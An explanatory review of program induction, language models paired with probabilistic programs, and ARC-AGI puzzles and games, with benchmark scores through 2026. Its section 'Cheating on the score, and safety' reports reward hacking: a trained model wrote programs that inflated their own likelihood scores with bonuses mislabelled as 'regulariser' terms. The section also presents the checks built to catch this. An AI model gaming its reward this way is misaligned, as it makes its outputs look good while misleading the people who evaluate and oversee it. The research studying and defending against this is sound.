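AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the puzzles, equivalent to 16 of the 120 tasks. It used about 30 seconds of processor time per task, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger call the score "on par" with the top three private scores of 2025, which is generous, because the winner scored 24.03 percent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). When they combined AlexNot with that winner, a neural system called NVARC, the pair scored 31.53 percent on the competition's leaderboard. The increase over 24.03 percent suggests that AlexNot solved some puzzles that NVARC missed, but it is only a rough guide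 to how much AlexNot added, because private tasks can differ in difficulty from those behind the leaderboard.

By December 2026, these scores were far below the best. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes language-model agents that write and test programs and that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25 percent. Programs were useful for these puzzles, but the strongest systems no longer searched for them using only hand-made operations.

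### Where the building blocks come from

DreamCoder goes furthest towards learning its own building blocks, but its designers still chose the operations it started with. They gave it a pen and arithmetic on angles for drawing, and a simulated hand for building towers. When Ellis and colleagues gave it little more than recursion, it needed about a year of total processor time, spread over 64 processors, to rediscover the standard list operations. They take this as a reason to build in more at the start, ideally the kind of core knowledge that children have.

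Other ARC systems also depend heavily on this choice. In *Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Rocha, Dutra and Santos Costa (2024) wrote a small language of objects and relations by hand to suit the puzzles. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* also presents a solver with a purpose-built language, which did 235 times better than brute force but solved only 13.5 percent of the original ARC's training puzzles and 3.5 percent of its evaluation puzzles. The evaluation score may be lower partly because a language designed around familiar puzzles can lack what new ones require, but the evaluation puzzles are also harder.

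More computation won't make up for a poor choice of primitives, because the computation a blind search needs rises steeply with the length of the program. A good guide, such as DreamCoder's network, helps much more, but it has to learn from problems the system can already solve. EMPA avoids most of the search by assuming that objects affect each other only on contact and that all objects of the same kind have the same effects. Those assumptions are sensible for its games, but they don't hold in a quarrel, where one person can upset another from across the room and the same remark may have no effect on someone else.

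All three systems also depend on fairly clean input. EMPA doesn't have to find the objects on a screen, and AlexNot receives grids with exact colours. DreamCoder can work from images of simple drawings, but for the towers it also received the position of every block. The systems can handle some kinds of noise. A second version of AlexNot recovers equations from sparse and noisy measurements, and DreamCoder can learn text patterns that have exceptions. But in both cases the designers had already decided what the numbers or characters were. In a video of a kitchen, a system would first have to work out which patches of colour belong to the same cup. Ellis and colleagues wrote that common-sense reasoning would "demand much more innovation".

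### Efficiency, cost and readability

Defenders of these systems can reply that efficiency matters as well as high scores. DreamCoder learns most functions from a handful of examples, EMPA learns a game in a few hundred moves, and AlexNot could attempt all 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for less than half a cent. If intelligence is efficiency in learning, as Chollet argued, these figures matter more than the scores of systems trained on a large part of the internet.

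However, the figures leave out the designers' work. Botvinick and colleagues had similarly counted a designer's experience as a form of pretraining. EMPA needs few moves partly because people had already worked out which rules such games tend to have, and the price of running AlexNot doesn't include the time spent writing its pattern-matchers.

Neural networks, like systems that search for symbolic programs, can learn from much less data than language models use. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half. It solved 44 percent of the original ARC puzzles in the public evaluation set, but only 7 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC trains a network on a single puzzle, with no other data. It looks for the network that gives the shortest description of the puzzle, so it applies AlexNot's principle without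 searching through symbolic programs. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition, reports that CompressARC solves roughly 20 to 34 percent of the original puzzles and 4 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot scores higher than both on ARC-AGI-2 and appears to be much cheaper to run.

The argument from readability is stronger. A person can read EMPA's rules for a game, see that the rule about the key is wrong, and correct it without changing anything else. This is harder to do with the weights of Double DQN. But code isn't always readable. DreamCoder's sorting program is easy to follow when written as five calls to functions like "*n*th largest", but Ellis and colleagues describe the same program as "long and cryptic" when it is written with the original operations. Much of the readability comes from concepts that people recognise, which a learned library will not always contain.

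Case and Danger present AlexNot as a demonstration of what purely symbolic methods can contribute, but they do not want AI to return to using only those methods. They propose that language models could write and improve programs like AlexNot.

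## Language models combined with probabilistic programs

Researchers have been combining language models with probabilistic programs since the early 2020s. The language model commonly proposes hypotheses or writes a model of a situation as code, and a separate probabilistic calculation works out how well they fit the evidence and what follows from them. A language model contains some information about almost every subject, so researchers don't have to design new primitives for each one, and its first guesses are often good enough to avoid most of the search. The calculation applies the same rules to every piece of evidence.

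Combining language models with probabilistic programs eases the two worst problems of program induction, but it complicates the wider case for program induction because the building blocks now come from a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text, the kind of system that supposedly lacked them.

### From sentences to code

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposes that understanding a sentence means translating it into a probabilistic program. Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code, translated sentences into Church, a probabilistic programming language that then handled the reasoning.

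In one of their examples, a short program generates random family trees, and Codex turns each sentence into a test that discards the trees in which the sentence is false. Suppose we learn that Avery and Blake are sisters, Charlie is their father, and Charlie is also Dana's grandfather. In most of the remaining trees, Dana's parent is Avery or Blake, with equal probability. "Blake has two kids" shifts the odds towards Blake. "Dana is an only child" then rules Blake out, because a child of Blake's would have a sibling. The program needs no special rule for this, since no tree in which Blake is Dana's parent passes all the tests.

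Vague language is harder to translate. In a story about athletes, Codex turned "pretty strong" into a strength above 60, where the average was 50, and "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. These thresholds are sensible but arbitrary, and the later reasoning treats them as exact. Codex also left out some implications. For example, "even working as a team" suggests that two players cooperated well, but the code recorded only that they lost.

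Wong and colleagues offered these examples as illustrations and did not compare the results with people's judgments. In most of the examples, the researchers had already decided what belonged in the model of the family or the tournament and had written it, so Codex only had to translate statements about it.

### The Model Synthesis Architecture

Deciding what belongs in a model is hard because almost anything a person knows might matter. A forecast for a boat race could depend on an old oar, a bad night's sleep or the weather. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people cope by building a small temporary model for each question, containing only what seems relevant. Its Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA) does this with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the same size that Centaur started from.

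In one of their scenarios, Kay beats Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war but pulls a shoulder muscle, which weakens Kay's pulling from then on. The MSA handles it in five steps:

1. **Translation.** Llama turns the facts and questions into code. Kay beat Avery in match 1, and `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match` is true of Kay in match 1. That function does not exist yet.
2. **Background knowledge.** Llama writes eight alternative descriptions, in ordinary English, of how things work in such a contest. In one of them, muscle injuries are rare, an injury affects later matches, and stronger athletes tend to try harder.
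3. **Dependencies.** With each description, Llama lists what depends on what. Here, an athlete's pull depends on strength, effort and earlier injuries. Llama then scores the eight versions, and the MSA keeps the best.
4. **Program.** Llama writes a complete probabilistic program that defines all the missing functions. Each athlete has a 5 percent chance of pulling a muscle in any match, and an injury reduces later pulls by 30 percent. If the program doesn't run, the MSA rejects it.
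5. **Inference.** The computer runs the program many times and answers the questions from the runs that match the facts.

If Kay has a strength of 60 and gives 80 percent effort, the program calculates a pull of 48 before the injury and 33.6 after it. A defeat in the third match would therefore lower the program's estimate of Kay's strength less than it would without the injury. Llama supplied the idea that an injury affects later matches, and the calculation determined how much the defeat should lower the estimate.

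Wong and colleagues compared the MSA with people in three experiments on invented contests in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first, 78 people read detailed explanations of how strength and other factors affected the results. In the second, 80 people read short descriptions and had to fill in most of this from common knowledge. In the third, 20 people read scenarios with an extra fact that someone else had made up, such as an energy drink or a lack of sleep. Each scenario came with eight questions about the athletes and future matches, and people gave five answers to each question to show how uncertain they were.

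In all three experiments, the MSA's answers were about as close to people's as one half of the participants' answers were to the other half's. Llama alone usually matched people less closely, whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The difference was greatest in the third experiment, while the two did about equally well in the biathlon scenarios. Llama's answers tended to shift too much in response to surprises. In one canoe-racing scenario, an athlete repeatedly lost to another but was once on the winning side. People still judged this athlete to be weaker than average, but Llama rated the athlete as particularly strong.

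The third experiment tested something narrower than the ability to reason about anything. The researchers chose nine extra facts from 81, each about a single athlete. They also gave Llama complete worked models of similar sports before it wrote its own. Even so, Llama could not represent facts such as an ankle injury in the fourth match until the researchers added an example of how to order events.

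They did not test any reasoning models, which they expected to do better alone and also to write better programs for the MSA. The experiments therefore show that programs made one language model's answers more like people's, but not whether a stronger model would need the programs.

### Rules in English and Python

The MSA selects one program for each simulated participant. Someone learning a rule from examples usually has to consider several possible rules, and the model of Piriyakulkij and colleagues maintains several hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an English description, which determines the prior, and a Python program, which determines the likelihood. The prior favours shorter descriptions. Bayes' rule combines the prior and likelihood into a posterior.

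Suppose a rule turns the list 5 into 5, 5. The language model, GPT-4, might suggest "repeat every number" and "repeat the first number", which both fit the example. For rules about lists, the prior is inversely proportional to the length of the description. If we measure length in words, the prior odds are 4 to 3 in favour of the first rule. In a second example, 1, 3 becomes 1, 1, 3, 3, which only the first rule reproduces. If each example has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the likelihood of the second example is 0.99 under the first rule and 0.01 under the other. The odds in favour of the first rule become 4/3 × 99, or 132 to 1.

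There are infinitely many possible rules, so the model keeps only a small set of hypotheses, called particles. When a new example arrives, GPT-4 uses the examples so far and the current set to propose a few new or revised hypotheses. The model weights each hypothesis by how well it explains all the examples and how simple it is. It then draws a new set at random according to these weights, so good hypotheses tend to be copied and bad ones dropped. This is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a standard method for updating probabilities as data arrive.

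A hypothesis that disappears can return only if GPT-4 proposes it again, so early examples can have a lasting influence. The model reproduced the anchoring that Thaker and colleagues found with number concepts when it used 70 particles, and the effect of distracting people with extra numbers to remember when it used 20.

On the 250 list rules of Rule and colleagues, the model made only five proposals per example, but its accuracy on the different rules matched people's far better than that of the earlier symbolic learner, which searched up to 500,000 programs. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also compared how accuracy changed from one example to the next on 100 of the rules. Their model came closest to people on 70. The symbolic learner and a version that used GPT-4 but considered all the examples at once each came closest on about half of the other 30.

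Comparing five proposals with 500,000 overstates the savings in computation, because each of the five uses a very large network already trained on a vast amount of text and code. The low number is still an advantage in a model of how people think, since people don't have time to consider many possibilities either. But GPT-4's training is very different from how a child learns, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an open question how people develop these abilities without so much data.

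*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses similar methods to infer programs that could have produced people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles.

### Choosing what to find out

Keeping several hypotheses also helps a learner decide which experiment to do next. Let *h* be a hypothesis, *e*<sub>1:*t*</sub> the examples so far, *ξ* a possible experiment and *e* its result. The model chooses the experiment with the greatest expected information gain:

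$$\xi^{*} = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{e}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(h \mid e_{1:t}, e)\,\|\,P(h \mid e_{1:t})\big)\Big]$$

*D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the result would change the learner's beliefs. Suppose four rules are equally likely and each makes a definite prediction. If all four predict the same result, the expected information gain is 0 bits. If three predict yes and one predicts no, it is 0.81 bits. If they split evenly, it is 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. Since there are endless possible experiments, GPT-4 suggests some, and the model calculates which is best.

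Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes and learn whether each one obeys a hidden rule. After seven experiments, players judged eight new arrangements. People were better at recognising arrangements that broke the rule than ones that obeyed it. The model showed the same pattern, while GPT-4 alone did not. The model also predicted people's answers better than a Bayesian learner built specially for the game. Giving the model more computation made its answers more like people's up to a point and then less like them, presumably because people don't consider that many hypotheses.

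The method can also choose questions to ask someone. In a shopping task where it had to discover which product a customer wanted, it asked more informative questions than a language model with ordinary prompts and found the preferred product more often. Here the language model judged directly how well an answer fitted each product, because an answer like "something gentle for dry hair" is hard to turn into a Python test.

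Piriyakulkij and colleagues left out reasoning models because they think the way people associate ideas is more like ordinary language-model training than the heavily supervised training that follows it. They also wanted many plausible guesses, whereas reasoning models learn to give a single answer that earns a reward. These are good reasons if the aim is to model people. But the "pure" language models in the comparisons were therefore far behind the best of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do without a separate probabilistic calculation.

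### Programs that predict what an action will do

In a code world model, the language model writes a program that takes the current situation and an action, and returns the next situation. A planner can then try out actions in the program before taking them. EMPA planned in much the same way, but its rules came from a language designed for its games. A code world model can use any rules that can be written in Python.

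WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, begins by acting at random and recording the results. A language model writes a program to reproduce these records, and WorldCoder uses the program to plan, still acting at random occasionally to explore. When the program predicts a result incorrectly, the language model revises it using the failed prediction. The language model also revises the program when the planner can't find a way to reach the goal. In simple grid worlds, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning. However, it assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

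PoE-World (Piriyakulkij, Ellis and others, 2025) replaces WorldCoder's single program with many small ones and combines their predictions, which lets it model random events. It learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a few observations, and an agent used them to plan successfully, including on new levels.

*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to simulated businesses, where some effects of a decision are certain and others are not. For example, if a pizzeria buys a better oven, the price and the shorter cooking time are certain, but the effect on demand is uncertain.

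CASSANDRA models deterministic effects with code. GPT-4.1-mini writes separate functions for whether an action is allowed, what it changes, and what would change anyway, such as the balance after paying salaries. When a prediction is wrong, GPT-4.1-mini suggests several changes to individual functions. CASSANDRA accepts a change only if it also improves predictions for other recorded events, which guards against fixes that work only for a single case.

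For the uncertain effects, CASSANDRA looks for a network of causal links, such as one from customer satisfaction to the number of customers. GPT-4.1-mini suggests some starting networks, and a search then alters their links to maximise

$$J(E) = \frac{1}{|D|}\log P(D \mid E) \;-\; \lambda_1\frac{|E|}{|V|^2} \;+\; \lambda_2\log P(E \mid V, \text{description})$$

Here *E* is the set of links, *V* the set of variables and *D* the recorded data. The first term rewards networks that fit the data, and the second penalises extra links. The third is a prior, for which CASSANDRA uses the probability that the language model answers "yes" when asked whether the links agree with the written description of the business. The constants *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> weight the last two terms.

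The table shows how planners performed over 50 simulated days with CASSANDRA and with some alternatives. WALL-E, an earlier system, uses a language model to predict the next situation directly.

| World model | Average final budget, coffee shop | Theme parks not bankrupt after 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| CASSANDRA | 9,951 | 95% |
| CASSANDRA without links between uncertain quantities | 4,853 | 29% |
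| CASSANDRA with links in a random chain | 988 | 47% |
| WALL-E, with two kinds of planner | – | 8% and 27% |

In the coffee shop, all the versions of CASSANDRA predicted the next day's figures about equally accurately. The version with the learned causal network still earned twice as much as its closest rival, because its network included the effect of satisfied customers bringing in more customers the same day. A model can predict well on average by using correlations that don't help a planner choose between actions. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring causal understanding from accurate prediction, although the comparison involved small, deliberately weakened models rather than large networks.

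CASSANDRA also had considerable help. The researchers specified which quantities were uncertain, and for the theme park they limited the causal network's predictions to six of them. The theme-park data came from 84 good runs by a planner with access to the true simulator. The businesses were themselves computer programs with documentation, so a program could describe them unusually well.

Learning was harder where the documentation was incomplete. In the theme park, a second copy of a ride adds less excitement than the first, but the documentation omits the formula. A version of WorldCoder that Lymperopoulos and colleagues adapted for the park never learned the formula, and stopped improving once it could explain 86.7 percent of its training data.

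### Training networks on the programs' answers

All the systems so far run programs to solve each new problem. Researchers can also use programs to train a network that then works without them. McCoy and Griffiths did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They took a Bayesian model that learns artificial languages from a few examples and used its prior to generate many such languages. Training on these gave a network starting weights from which it could learn a new language quickly.

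McCoy and Griffiths call this distilling a prior. The resulting network could learn artificial languages from few examples, much like the Bayesian model. It could also learn from millions of words of English, which would have been impractical for the Bayesian model. But as with the networks trained on the number game, its preference for structured rules came from a symbolic model.

Zhang and colleagues' Program-based Posterior Training applies a related idea to everyday judgments. A language model writes the scenarios and programs, following steps similar to the MSA's. In one scenario, teams of five watchmakers compete, and Felix's team loses every time, with mostly different teammates. The program estimates Felix's skill at about 34 on a scale where 100 is the best. The estimate isn't lower because Felix competed only three times, each time with four teammates.

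Zhang and colleagues produced 14,912 scenarios about sports, healthcare and other subjects, with nearly 60,000 questions. They used the answers to train two small language models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2 with 7 billion. The models learned to match the program's whole distribution. If the program gives the answer *k* a probability of *p<sub>k</sub>* and the language model gives it *q<sub>k</sub>*, training minimises

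$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

This is lowest when the two distributions are identical. Training on the full distribution worked better than training on its average alone, which suggests that the models also learned from the programs' uncertainty.

On sports scenarios with new patterns of results, the trained Llama model accounted for 77.5 percent of the variation in people's average answers, up from 50.9 percent before training. Programs written by the MSA accounted for 76.9 percent. A fairly small network could therefore learn to match people's answers to these questions about as well as the programs did. This weakens the case for running explicit programs during reasoning but supports using them in training.

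Surprisingly, the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model from Google, were further from the programs' answers than those of the small Llama model before any extra training. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that even strong models reason badly under uncertainty. But a language model wrote the programs used as the standard. If Gemini made different assumptions about how much fatigue or teamwork matters, it would have scored worse even if those assumptions were reasonable.

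At least one of the published answers looks wrong. In a story about pickleball, Tariq and Leo win comfortably in calm, cool weather and narrowly in great heat. They then lose narrowly to Sarah and Maya in a strong wind, in their third doubles match of the day. The question is how likely Tariq and Leo would be, from 0 to 100, to win a rematch comfortably on a calm, cool morning. The program's answer is 0. It may have followed the general instructions for these scenarios, in which a low number means that the first team will probably win, but this question uses the opposite scale.

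Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the programs. They checked some of them against programs from the MSA and found close agreement, but a language model had written those too. The comparison with people is better evidence, because people's answers did not come from a program, but it covers only sports. Models trained only on sports also improved on healthcare scenarios, but those scenarios have much the same form, in that some groups of patients "respond better" than others, just as some teams beat others.

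Tests from other sources avoid this problem. On OpenEstimate, which tests estimates of real-world quantities, the Llama model's average error fell from 29.0 to 23.3. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, its accuracy rose only from 60.0 to 61.2 percent, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 28 to 11 percentage points. Applying a standard adjustment to the untrained model's confidence instead reduced the gap to 10 points, and combining the two methods reduced it to 7. The training therefore taught the models something useful beyond the programs' assumptions. These results still don't show that the programs were right where Gemini disagreed with them.

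### Cheating on the score, and safety

A language model can also write programs that score highly without explaining anything. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model by trial and error to write probabilistic programs for three yes-or-no results. Three such results have eight possible combinations, and the probabilities that a proper program assigns to those combinations add up to 1. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the program assigned to the actual results, so a proper program could not score above zero.

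In both training runs, some programs were breaking this rule by the fifth step. The highest rewards ranged from 7 to 20, and even a reward of 7 corresponds to a "probability" of about 1,100. These programs added a bonus to their own scores, sometimes labelled as something legitimate, such as a "regulariser" or "smoothness" term. Fewer than 5 percent of the working programs contained the kind of term that makes such bonuses possible, but a system that keeps the highest-scoring program would tend to pick one with an added bonus.

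Karwowski and colleagues designed a restricted language that forbids such bonuses and requires a program to use each piece of data exactly once. They proved that programs in this language cannot cheat this way. Automatic checks inspired by the language rejected all 20 cheating programs in one test. But the restrictions also limit which models can be written. Only 62 percent of 1,163 published statistical models would fit a practical version of the language with minor changes or none.

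People's ability to check such programs also matters for safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), co-written by Tenenbaum, proposes that developers write down a model of the world and a precise definition of safe behaviour, then prove that an AI system's actions will be safe according to that model. Probabilistic programs suit this plan because they are easier to read and analyse than a network's weights. But such a proof is only as reliable as the model, and the checks of Karwowski and colleagues can confirm that a program's probabilities add up without confirming that they are right. Reading the program may not reveal the error either. CASSANDRA's coffee-shop network includes a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk, which is easy to notice among eight variables but would be easy to miss among thousands. Each link also relies on a small neural network, which is no easier to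 read than any other. Someone reading quickly might also have accepted the bonuses labelled "regulariser", since many legitimate statistical models contain a term with that name.

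## Abstract puzzles and unfamiliar games: the ARC tests

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to be easy for people and hard for systems that rely on memorised patterns. For years, low scores on them were among the best evidence that deep learning could not abstract. The scores are now very high, so the debate is now about how the systems reach them.

### One puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Here is a small invented puzzle, in which *g* is grey, *r* is red and a dot is an empty square:

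```
example 1                 example 2                 test
. . g . .    . . r . .    g . . . .    r . . . .    . . . . .
g . g . .    g . r . .    g . . . g    r . . . g    . . . . g
g . g . g    g . r . g    g . g . g    r . g . g    g . g . g
```

After the first example, the rule could be "make the middle bar red" or "make the tallest bar red". The second example rules out the first of these. However, "make any bar that touches the top edge red" still fits both examples, and it would leave the test grid unchanged. Most people would make the right-hand bar red without considering that rule. To do the same, a solver needs similar expectations about which rules are likely. It also has to see the columns of squares as bars.

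Real grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, and every puzzle has its own rule. According to *ARCANA* (2026), a solver gets two attempts and must get every square right in one of them, so an answer that is 99 percent correct scores zero.

ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A puzzle may require several steps, or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to work out. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

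### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of games, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The games use no words, numbers or familiar pictures, but they assume core knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things may fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether a single program that solved both could be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. DreamCoder uses the same principle when it looks for patterns that its programs share.

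Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work in different ways. ARC Prize uses half of these, the "semi-private" games, to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The other half are for the annual competition, in which entries run offline.

### Counting moves against people

The score for a game depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the player takes *a*, the level score is

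$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115 percent. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline therefore earns 25 percent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a player who matches the baseline on the first four levels but takes twice as many moves on the last gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, or 75 percent. The score for a whole game cannot exceed 100 percent.

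The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of moves on each level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, because one fortunate early choice could set the standard for everyone else. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median number of moves among players who completed the level. It also raised the maximum level score from 100 to 115 percent, so that a good player could make up for one poor level. The two changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, so they do not explain the large rise later in the year.

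They do allow a player to get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level. In a five-level game, someone who scores 115 percent on each of the first four levels can take almost 20 percent more moves than the baseline on the last and still score 100 percent overall.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games and kept only games that at least two people had finished, which is why it says humans can solve all of them. In the published results for the 25 public games, however, people finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The human baseline for each level also leaves out anyone who got stuck on that level. An AI system that scores 100 percent has therefore done far better than the average participant.

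### From 20 percent to 100 percent

The table shows how scores have changed. Competition entries run on limited hardware without internet access, while companies' models have no such limits, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
| 2024 | Best competition result | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
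| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| 2025 | Competition winner, NVARC | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | ARC-AGI-2 / ARC-AGI-3 | 92.5% / 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-1 / 2 / 3 | 98.5% / 95.8% / 100% |
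| December 2026 | Competition winner, Yi-Chia Chen | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

The 2020 winner searched for programs built from hand-written operations, and most entrants did the same for the next three years, but scores improved little. Then o3, an early reasoning model, did well on the original puzzles by working through them at length before answering.

Games were harder for AI models than puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 percent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 percent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize had examined 160 attempts at the games earlier in the year by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1 percent. In some attempts, the model noticed what a move did but never worked out the general rule. In others, it mistook the game for a familiar one,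 or finished a level without learning anything it could use on the next. These are the kind of failures of abstraction that critics of deep learning had in mind. Six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, GPT-6 Astra had almost completely overcome them.

The foundation announced its 2026 competition results on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent.

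### How solvers find the answer

A solver can approach the puzzle with the bars by induction or by transduction. In induction, it states a rule, usually as a program: find the bars, measure them and make the tallest one red. It can then run the program on the examples and reject it if any square is wrong. This check is an advantage of induction, although a wrong rule can pass it, as the one about the top edge would. In transduction, a network predicts the colours of the answer directly from the examples and the test grid, which can work even when the rule is hard to put into code.

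Much of the progress in the 2024 and 2025 competitions came from test-time training, in which a network continues to learn from the puzzle it has to answer. In the bars puzzle, it could practise by treating the second example as the question and the first as its only clue, then swapping the two. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each, and changing the colours gives many more. The network adjusts its weights on these practice puzzles before it predicts the answer. NVARC won in 2025 by combining test-time training with a large set of artificial puzzles, at a cost of about 20 cents per puzzle.

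Vakde's small transformer uses the same idea without earlier training. It learns from all the puzzles together but also learns a separate set of numbers for each one, which can store what is specific to that puzzle's rule. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper award in 2025, has only 7 million weights. It improves a draft answer by passing it repeatedly through the same small network, and it solved 45 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In 2026, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. None of these networks writes a symbolic program, and they all score well below the best systems.

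Another approach is to propose an answer, find what is wrong with it, revise it and repeat. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this a refinement loop and treats it as the main development of 2025. The proposal doesn't have to be a program. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a solver by Jeremy Berman in which a language model revises instructions written in plain English. It scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A solver that builds up a library of programs, as DreamCoder does, scored 77.1 and 26.0 percent. Both make the rule explicit, but the English version relies on a language model to carry it out. For these puzzles, stating a rule and checking it seems to matter more than writing it in code.

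By late 2026, the leading competition systems included agents that write and test code. In Frieder's system, several copies of an open language model each work separately on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, writing programs and testing them on the examples. Another agent then compares their solutions and may revise the answers. For games, the agent makes a few moves at a time to test a hypothesis, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful code. This is recognisably program induction, with a language model proposing the programs. But Frieder attributes the results to many choices about training, design and computing, not to any single component.

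### How much the harness contributes

A player also has to remember what happened earlier in the game, and how much an AI model can remember depends on the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model can carry forward only the notes it includes in its reply. The version in use in July also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game became too long.

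OpenAI suspected that this explained much of GPT-5.6's poor showing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the model's reasoning and condenses old material instead of deleting it. According to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games, while it wrote a sixth as much text.

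ARC Prize now reports results with both kinds of harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score on the semi-private games of 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the one that uses OpenAI's memory features. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent with those features, compared with 35.2 percent without them. The differences were similar for other models. With the two kinds of harness, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 and 100 percent.

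Constantin (2026) gives the sceptical reading in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The headline figure does depend on the harness, but much the same memory features took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3 percent, and on easier games. These features also give the model no information about the games, and human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. So the 99.9 percent is a fair measure of what Astra can work out, while the 62.7 percent also depends on how well it chooses what to write down.

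The objection is stronger against a harness that people designed for these particular games. ARC Prize tested one from Duke University whose designers had worked with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of another game, but the score stayed at 0 on a different one. With the harness in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1 percent on the public games, compared with 13.3 percent without it. Part of such a gain can come from strategies the designers supplied, much as an induction system can benefit from a well-chosen domain-specific language.

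### Astra's notation

Astra developed its own shorthand in the notes it carried forward. In one game, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote the three-step plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note recorded which square to click to operate each mechanism. In a different game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to keep track of the turn, the player's position, whether the player was carrying anything, and which way the player was facing.

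ARC Prize describes the notes as algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language. The symbols stand for objects and operations, and Astra can combine them in new ways, as a symbolic model requires. However, the network has to interpret the notes itself, because no computer runs them as a program. The published examples also give no probabilities for competing rules.

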